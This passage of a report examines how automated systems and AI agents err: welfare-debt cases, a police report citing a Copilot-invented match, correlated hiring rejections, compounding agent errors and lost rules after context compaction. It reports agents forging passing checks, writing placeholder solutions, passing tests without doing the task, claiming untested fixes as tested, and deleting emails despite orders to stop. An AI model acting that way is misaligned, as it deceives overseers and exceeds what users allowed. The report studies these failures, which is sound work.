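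Appeals could have revealed the problem, but they resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. A successful appeal corrects only one case unless someone investigates why so many appeals succeed.

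Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

### What carries over to learned systems

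Robodebt and MiDAS mostly followed rules that people had written. Australia's Royal Commission called Robodebt "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because its rules stayed the same until someone changed them. The two cases therefore provide no evidence of how often a model trained on data would make such mistakes. A trained model might have recognised irregular work and raised fewer false debts.

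An agency can treat a model's estimate as a fact, send it to a collections office and require the person to disprove it, just as it can with an average. Greater accuracy reduces the number of people harmed, but staff may be less likely to believe those who are. A system that is right 99 percent of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and staff who rarely see a mistake have good reason to doubt the next person who complains.

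Errors in a learned system may also be harder to find and undo. Australian government lawyers recognised the problem with averaging before the system existed, from a description of the proposal. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it. But a learned model may fail for a group nobody thought to define, such as people with two part-time jobs and an unusual pay cycle. An agency might then have to re-examine every decision to find out whom it had harmed.

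### A football match that never happened

A generative AI system can introduce an error earlier, by supplying a false fact to the people who prepare a decision. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised a Birmingham safety group about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group confirmed its advice that Maccabi fans should get no tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report of their evidence. The report, dated 24 October, cited a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

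The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but the force had lost track of where it came from. The chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search, then corrected this in January 2026, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

The force had a unit for checking intelligence, but some of the material in the report never went through it. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke also found that the force had held to a one-sided view of the visiting fans. A false claim that fitted this view was less likely to raise suspicion.

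How far AI influenced the ban is less clear. The invented match appeared in writing eight days after the original recommendation, and Cooke found that the police had not mentioned it in their briefing on 16 October. But the safety group intended to rely on the written report when it considered the question afresh. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only the invented match to AI. Another was the claim that 5,000 police were on duty when Maccabi Tel Aviv played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

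The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributes a larger role to AI. The parliamentary committee concluded from confidential evidence that some of the main claims about disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers repeated them to the safety group and to MPs. Outsiders cannot check that evidence. The query's claims could have affected the original recommendation only if someone ran it before 16 October.

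In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog, announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken false information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Microsoft could not reproduce the reported output, according to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report*. That is weak evidence either way, because an assistant may answer the same question differently on another day. To trace such an error later, an organisation has to save the query and the answer.

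### When many organisations use the same system

People wrongly turned down by one employer, lender or insurer can usually try another. This helps less when the other organisation uses the same software or software with similar weaknesses. Errors are *correlated* when a mistake in one place makes the same mistake elsewhere more likely.

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same system with the same settings and information, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 10 percent.

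Different products can also share a weakness. If one applicant in ten has a career gap, and each product wrongly rejects 55 percent of these applicants but only 5 percent of the others, each product's overall rate of wrongful rejection is still 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10 percent. Even if the products' errors are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject an applicant is about 0.1 × 0.55¹⁰, or one in 4,000.

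| Screening software | Wrongly rejected at least once | Wrongly rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 6,513 people | Almost certainly nobody |
| Ten different systems with a shared weakness | 4,611 people | 2 or 3 people |
| One shared system | 1,000 people | 1,000 people |

In all three cases, the average applicant receives one wrong rejection, and an auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same 10 percent error rate. With one shared system, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are get rejected by all ten employers. That may leave them unemployed, whereas a single wrong rejection usually does little harm.

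*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used software from the company pymetrics to assess applicants through online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received a negative recommendation for every one. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. The paper's own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted fewer people rejected everywhere than were observed.

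This was partly because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played the assessment games badly once could be judged on those results in every application for most of a year. Employers generally had different models, but 42 models were used for positions at more than one company.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in the kinds of jobs and applicants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a vendor. The pymetrics study shows that rejections were correlated, but not that they were wrong, because it did not test whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well.

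The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of applicants against 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so everyone was suitable for something by the software's own standards. But people apply for only a few jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, applicants had to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in 1,000. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed to apply for only ten.

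Buying from different vendors may not restore independence if their products use similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants failed to reach the top quarter of any firm's ranking, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings were independent. The simulated share was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company or the latest models. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the jobs, in which case the models were correct to rank them low.

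*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared ranking need not exclude the same people everywhere. If ten firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate from one list, the tenth firm hires the person ranked tenth. The firms fill as many posts as they would with ten separate lists. This argument holds where employers compete for a limited number of candidates. But every firm can still turn away an applicant who falls below a fixed cut-off they all use, or one whom the shared system wrongly ranks so low that the firms fill their posts first.

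## How errors accumulate over the steps of a workflow

Robodebt repeated one faulty calculation in many people's cases. An agent can build on a faulty result many times within a single case, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. A low error rate per step can therefore produce a high failure rate per task. The simplest calculation of that failure rate assumes that mistakes are independent, but mistakes in recorded runs are not independent.

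### Multiplying the chances of success

If an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right, and each step has the same probability *p* of success regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that a step goes right | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent | 90 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent |
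| 95 percent | 60 percent | 21 percent | 0.6 percent |

To complete 100-step tasks nine times out of ten, the agent would have to get about 99.9 percent of its steps right.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately lengthened tasks, for example by adding permission checks to a job on a computer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. Success fell sharply as tasks grew, as the formula predicts, but the number of steps at which agents failed varied widely. Agents controlling a simulated robot could fail after a few steps, while web agents handled a similar number, so a value of *p* measured in one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

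The formula also depends on the number of steps the task requires, which can be much smaller than the number an agent takes. In an example from the same paper, finding and buying headphones under $200 requires eight actions. If an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of the eight, the task is still a short one.

### A half-life for agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it rather than by its number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long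 an agent works.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. The *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Setting S(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1.25), or 0.32*h*. An agent that completes three-hour tasks half the time should thus complete one-hour tasks about 80 percent of the time.

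The constant-hazard model does not fit the data well. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, about a third as long. METR's estimate was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves for 20 AI systems on METR's tasks, and for 19 of them the 80 percent horizon was at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The constant-hazard model therefore overestimates how reliable agents are on short tasks.

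In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a more flexible curve suited the data better. This is the Weibull curve,

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls with time if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 15 percent of the 50 percent horizon, or 21 minutes for GPT-5.

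The choice of curve matters far more at high reliability. For GPT-5, a constant hazard implies a 99 percent horizon of about two minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 implies about seven seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete with 99 percent reliability.

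Long horizons have also become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

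### Why the hazard only seems to fall

The hazard can fall over a set of runs even if no agent becomes safer as it works, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose agents start 100 easy tasks, with a 1 percent chance of failure at each step, and 100 hard ones, with a 20 percent chance. At the first step, 21 of the 200 runs fail, or about 10 percent. After ten steps, about 90 easy tasks and 11 hard ones are still going, and only about 3 percent of those runs fail at the next step. The rate has dropped because most of the hard tasks have already failed, and each remaining run is as likely to fail at its next step as it was at its first. A falling hazard alone is therefore not enough reason for a supervisor to relax after the first hour.

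Zhao proves that METR's curves are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. When the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or even rising. METR's data contain many tasks of different lengths but never the same task at two lengths.

Repeated runs show that tasks differ in difficulty for a model even when people need about the same time for them. METR runs each task about six times. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of tasks would have given six identical results.

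The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

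Zhao tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the result of the one before. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) on the short version, but in only 573 of 800 (72 percent) on the long one. For a second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

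On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words). So the chance of getting a step right depends on the task around it, which *p*ⁿ does not account for. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting up a long job might help agents in the same way, as long as something checks the value passed from one part to the next. The experiment used small models and pure arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect in real agent work is unknown.

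### What annotators found in 2,518 runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps instead of final scores. They collected 2,518 runs, in which agents fixed problems in real software projects (565 runs), carried out tasks by typing commands in a terminal, which the paper calls computer use (1,851), or analysed biological data (102). Software runs averaged 28 steps and terminal runs 33, and some runs reached 200.

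Annotators marked a step as wrong if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed to a decision, instead of only reading something.
- The decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on which step it was had a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For software and terminal work, the researchers also checked and standardised step-by-step labels from earlier datasets, including *CodeTracer* (2026). These runs used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may well make fewer mistakes.

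Mistakes came in clusters:

| Kind of work | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0 percent | 40.4 percent |
| Terminal | 5.3 percent | 58.1 percent |

These rates define a model with two states, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was right. In software work, the long-run share of wrong steps is

0.030 / (0.030 + 1 − 0.404) = 0.048, or 4.8 percent.

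If a step that follows a correct step has a 0.970 chance of being correct, and the first step is treated the same way, the chance that a 28-step run contains no mistakes is 0.970²⁸, or about 43 percent. If mistakes were just as common but independent, each step would have a 0.952 chance of being correct, and the chance of a run without mistakes would be 0.952²⁸, or about 25 percent. Clustered mistakes fall in fewer runs, with more in each, so multiplying the average accuracy of the steps overestimates how many runs go wrong and underestimates how many mistakes those runs contain.

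### Does one mistake cause the next?

Errors could cluster for two reasons. Agents may build on their mistakes, as when a misread date stays in the prompt and later steps rely on it. The task may also be hard or the agent weak, in which case the next step would probably have been wrong even without the first error.

An invented example shows how much this second explanation could account for. Suppose agents get 1 percent of steps wrong in nine out of ten runs and 40 percent wrong in the rest, and that no mistake affects later steps. Across all the runs, a step would be wrong 3.5 percent of the time after a correct step and 33 percent of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the pattern in the software runs.

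The number of runs without a mistake helps to separate the explanations. In this invented mixture, 68 percent of 28-step runs would contain no mistake, compared with 43 percent in the two-state model, where all runs are alike. The labels give a figure between the two for software, and far above the two-state model for terminal work:

| Kind of work | Independent mistakes | Two-state model | Actual runs |
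|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 25 percent | 43 percent | 54 percent |
| Terminal | 2 percent | 17 percent | 55 percent |

Runs also differ in length, and shorter runs have fewer chances to go wrong, which explains part of the gap between the last two columns. The rest of the gap suggests that some runs were much more prone to mistakes than others from the start. The 829 terminal runs with at least one mistake averaged 7.5 wrong steps each.

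The labels may also exaggerate how far mistakes spread. An agent that pursues one bad plan for five steps can have five steps labeled as wrong because of one bad decision. To measure the causal effect of one mistake on the next, researchers would have to copy a run at a point where everything was right, insert a mistake into some of the copies and compare what followed. Rahman and colleagues only observed runs, so their 14-fold increase in software work (and 11-fold in terminal work) is better understood as an upper limit on that effect.

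### Root faults and their consequences

Rahman and colleagues also had a language model read each run and sort the labelled mistakes into *root* faults, which are new mistakes, and *cascades*, which are consequences of earlier ones. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a program is installed (a root fault) and then issue four commands that the computer rejects (cascades).

The published shares imply that about 45 percent of all mistakes were root faults. The proportion fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third. This decline supports the idea that mistakes spread, because the mistakes were classified by the content of the steps and not only by their order. However, a model did the classifying, so the causes it assigned are not established. A second model's classifications matched moderately well on which mistakes were root faults (kappa 0.64),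 but poorly on the finest categories (0.30).

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, were the most common mistakes, making up 45 percent of the total but only 24 percent of first mistakes. Errors in reasoning and planning made up 35 percent of all mistakes and 46 percent of first ones. A developer who counts error messages will therefore find many rejected commands, and may fix how the agent writes commands when the cause is a false assumption from ten steps earlier. Wang, Bai and colleagues likewise found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer.

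In 588 of the failed runs (43 percent), annotators found no wrong step. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as the gradual result of several weak decisions, though annotators may also have missed some mistakes. Either way, a method that looks for the first mistake will find nothing to repair in these runs.

### How feedback rescues a run

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs. The rate was 72 percent in software runs and 19 percent in terminal runs.

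A comparison with runs that had no labelled mistake makes the contrast clearer. These success rates follow from the published shares:

| Kind of work | Runs without a labelled mistake | Runs with one |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 76 percent solved | 72 percent solved |
| Terminal | About 50 percent solved | 19 percent solved |

In software work, mistakes had hardly any effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded. The *p*ⁿ model, in which a single mistake ruins the task, is badly wrong for this kind of work.

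Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests. A software project usually comes with programs that check whether the code works. If an agent breaks something, a test fails and often shows where, and once the agent fixes it, the test passes. This works even if the agent never understands its original mistake. In 76 percent of the software runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it in its written reasoning. In terminal work, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a repair.

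Noticing a mistake seems to help little without such a check. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed a mistake and agents that didn't had recovery rates within two percentage points of each other. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, similarly reports from other research that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside information.

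The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. The terminal tasks were harder overall, and the mistakes agents made on them may have been more serious. Nobody removed the software agents' tests to see whether they recovered less often. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and the differences between domains directional, meaning that they are more confident in the direction of the effects than in their size.

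Much office work has no equivalent of a software test. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, no program reports a failure. Before sending a refusal, a shop could have separate software compare the delivery date the agent used with the courier's record. Such checks are harder to write when the quality of the work is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

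### Silent failure and fabricated success

A *silent failure* is a failed run whose last step shows no sign that anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues count a failure as silent if annotators labelled the last step correct. They found that 84.1 percent of failed runs were silent (they also report 83.5 percent). The rate was 71 percent in software work and 88 percent in terminal work.

Some of these failures are silent by definition, because if annotators found no mistake in a failed run, its last step must be labeled "correct". Excluding those runs, about 70 percent of the failures were silent. In these, the agent made an identifiable mistake and then took at least one more step that looked fine by itself. In the refund case, the last step was to close the case after sending the decision, which is normal procedure. Only someone who checked the delivery date would know that the decision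 was wrong.

Supervisors who read only the end of a run will therefore miss most failures. Software that watches for error messages will miss them too, unless it caught the message that appeared 20 steps earlier. Reading every step is slow, and even strong language models usually failed to find the first mistake in the software and terminal runs.

An agent can also produce false evidence that it succeeded, which distinguishes this *fabricated success* from silent failure. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. If the false evidence passes automatic scoring, the run is counted as solved instead of failed. Some of the runs scored as solved had also caused irreversible damage.

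Fabrication was most common in open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check. Rahman and colleagues give no rate for it, but they identified it among the 48 mistakes, out of nearly 7,000, that fit none of their 88 prepared categories. That suggests it was rare, although a convincing fabrication is the kind of mistake annotators are most likely to miss. A fabricated result alone does not show that the agent planned to deceive anyone, since a model may write a placeholder and later treat it as finished work.

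Tests can help an agent recover from errors, but an agent that can see the tests can also pass them by writing code that gives the expected answers only in the tested cases. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software tasks, reflect weak tests or solutions that leaked into the models' training data. METR searches its runs for cases where an agent passed the scoring without doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

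### Succeeding every time

A success rate averaged over many tasks does not show whether an agent will succeed again at a task it has done before. Two measures with similar names answer different questions about repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent,

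pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines *outcome consistency* as (2*p* − 1)² averaged over tasks, where *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task. It is 1 if, on each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task.

Two hypothetical agents both succeed 60 percent of the time. Agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, while Agent B has a 60 percent chance of solving each task.

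| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| pass@5 | 60 percent | 99 percent |
| pass^5 | 60 percent | 8 percent |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent B is better for writing code that a programmer can test, because the programmer can run the agent five times and keep a version that works. Agent A is better for handling refunds, where every attempt takes effect. A shop could learn which refunds Agent A gets wrong and give those to a clerk, while Agent B could make a mistake on any refund.

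Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases, much as employers that share screening software tend to make mistakes about the same applicants. Using several agents therefore does not necessarily make a workflow more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, how well an agent copes with these changes and failures, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones in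 the general tasks.

The parts of the score changed in different ways. Agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone rephrased the request. Their average confidence came closer to their success rate, but on the general tasks they became no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. A rule that sends doubtful cases to a person would therefore do little to catch their errors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

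Some of the lag comes from how the score works. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on outcome consistency, although it has become more useful. The score also penalises agents for taking different routes to the same result or varying in cost, which matters to an auditor or a budget manager but may not matter to a customer. Five runs are also too few to estimate consistency accurately. Agent B's true consistency is 0.04, but estimates from five runs would average about 0.23. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and they tested only one harness on each set of tasks.

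METR's data give a more favourable picture of progress. METR reports that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time (the 80 percent horizon) has grown about as fast as the length they complete half the time (the 50 percent horizon). Requiring repeated success shortens the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which agents had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon.

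The two sets of results are compatible. Agents may now almost always complete a one-hour task that they used to complete half the time. But if people respond by giving them eight-hour tasks, the agents may fail about as often as before, with more steps to check in each run.

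## Errors that arrive through messages, memory and tool results

An agent's mistake often begins with a claim the agent did not check. The claim may come from another agent's message, notes saved in an earlier session, a summary of the agent's own work, or text returned by a tool. The harness puts all of these into the same prompt as the user's instructions, often without marking which statements anyone has verified.

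### Why an intact record can still be wrong

Ordinary software can check that nothing has altered or damaged a stored record. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this is not enough for an agent, because whether a record is correct also depends on where it came from and what it means. In the refund case, the first agent's note that the customer claimed outside the return period would pass any such check. An authorised agent wrote it, the database stored it correctly and the second agent read it word for word. But the note was false, and it left out the delivery date that would have exposed the mistake.

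A claim can also come to sound more certain as agents pass it on. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run by HyperAgent, a system in which a planning agent delegates programming work to other agents. HyperAgent had to fix a slider that blocked other on-screen controls in a plotting library.

1. One agent ran a test script, which opened a window and printed only a message about fonts.
2. The agent noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand.
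3. Its report to the planner nevertheless concluded that the problem "has been resolved", then added: "The above output is just an example".
4. The planner thanked it for the results, stated that the solution "has been tested" and ended the task.

Nobody had completed the test. The message arrived intact, but the planner dropped its caveat.

### Wrong values from tools

Agents are more likely to notice when a tool reports an error than when it returns a wrong answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made a tool fail once per trial while agents worked with simulated services such as file storage and travel booking. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others kept the result's format but altered its content, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

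| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3 percent |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8 percent |
| The correct result | 26.8 percent |

Agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of the trials with a wrong value, so they let about four in ten pass. They also reported problems in a quarter of the trials without a fault, so some of their reports in the faulty trials may have been reactions to something else. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem, and its judgments matched a human's on 86 percent of the 92 trials that both assessed.

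Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their plans more often but did not recover more often. Telling the agent to check each result did not improve detection, although Kraishan tested this on only two versions of one Claude model. In an earlier experiment with a faulty calculator, a short warning did help. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

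### Messages that lose part of their content

In an experiment of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When Messages Go Wrong*) dropped, delayed or altered a message after one agent had written it and before another read it. The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 percent of those failed. The researchers caused the faults, so this figure does not show how often messages go wrong in ordinary use.

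Among the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign. The share was 76.2 percent when part of a message's content was missing. The receiving agent could still read the rest of the message, so it worked with that.

Agents arranged in a flat layout still succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3 percent for agents in a chain and 3.2 percent for agents in a hierarchy. In matched comparisons, nearly all of this advantage came from runs where the fault was in a message delivering results or evidence to the agent that made the final check or decision. In the flat layout, that agent could often get the same evidence by another route. When the fault affected an instruction or a tool result, the layouts performed almost identically.

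Switching to the flat layout fixed 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching to another model fixed at most 4.5 percent. But an alternative helps only if the same error hasn't reached it. For example, if a shop's customer and shipping databases both copied a wrong date from the same file, comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

Compaction, which replaces an agent's long history with a shorter one, can remove limits the user set. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw framework to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In Yue's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The agent then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop, according to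 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation 100 times with an open model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's rule. Repeating the rule after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

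In the researchers' wider tests, summaries kept only 17 percent of such rules on average. Longer histories made the loss worse. In one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90 percent of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the history grew towards 100,000.

Most of those tests used open models, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses with leading commercial models. The researchers gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with programmers, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

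Scores on standard tests may not reveal this loss. Agents in these tests can usually recover the state of their work by rereading their files, but a rule the user stated only in conversation is stored nowhere else. Among the models for which the comparison was informative, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same when compaction happened earlier and more often.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening an agent's history from the effect of losing the limits on its actions. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full history or a summary that kept those limits. When the summary omitted the limits, agents exceeded their authority 87 percent of the time. The researchers chose scenarios that readily produced this behaviour, so 87 percent is not a typical rate, but the comparison is good evidence that the missing limits caused the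 violations.

A simple remedy is to have separate software extract the user's rules and attach them to every summary. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this, more than 90 percent of the rules survived.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Experiments with planted faults show what can happen, but not where errors enter in ordinary runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 recorded failures of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. They traced each failure back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached it, which came at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. The failure typically became visible after a further 67 percent of the run.

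In 40 runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed. In 10, an agent misread or ignored something it had observed. In 10 runs, a managing agent also gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question. Agents kept and reused the wrong information in 74 runs, often by sending it to another agent, which then acted on it.

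The evidence needed to correct the error was usually available:

- In 68 runs (72 percent), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure appeared.
- In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), an agent received the evidence but nobody acted on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.
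- An agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong in 29 runs (31 percent).
- Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan. No response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the new plan kept the false belief, and the problem returned in another form.

In a run outside this sample, the agent that renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" followed the same pattern. The company directory then listed two people named Alex Turner. The agent opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex". It could see both the duplicate name and the wrong recipient, but it continued as though Alex had received the question. It had never asked Alex anything, yet it was still waiting for his reply when the run ended.

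The study's main limitation is that a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and no humans repeated the annotation to measure agreement. Wang, Wen and colleagues did compare Claude's results with existing human labels for 88 runs. Claude chose the same step as the humans in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Its choice was within one step of theirs in 52 runs (59 percent).

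Some difference is unsurprising, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and a false assumption may have entered the plan earlier. The researchers checked the 11 later cases by hand and found that most of the human-labelled steps were real errors, which the agents had repaired. But this comparison tests only where the trouble began, so the figures for unused evidence still depend on Claude's reading.

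The sample also contains only failed runs, so it excludes any run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, discarded the false belief and succeeded. The 88 percent therefore does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, and the finding that no response removed the error is less surprising than it first seems.

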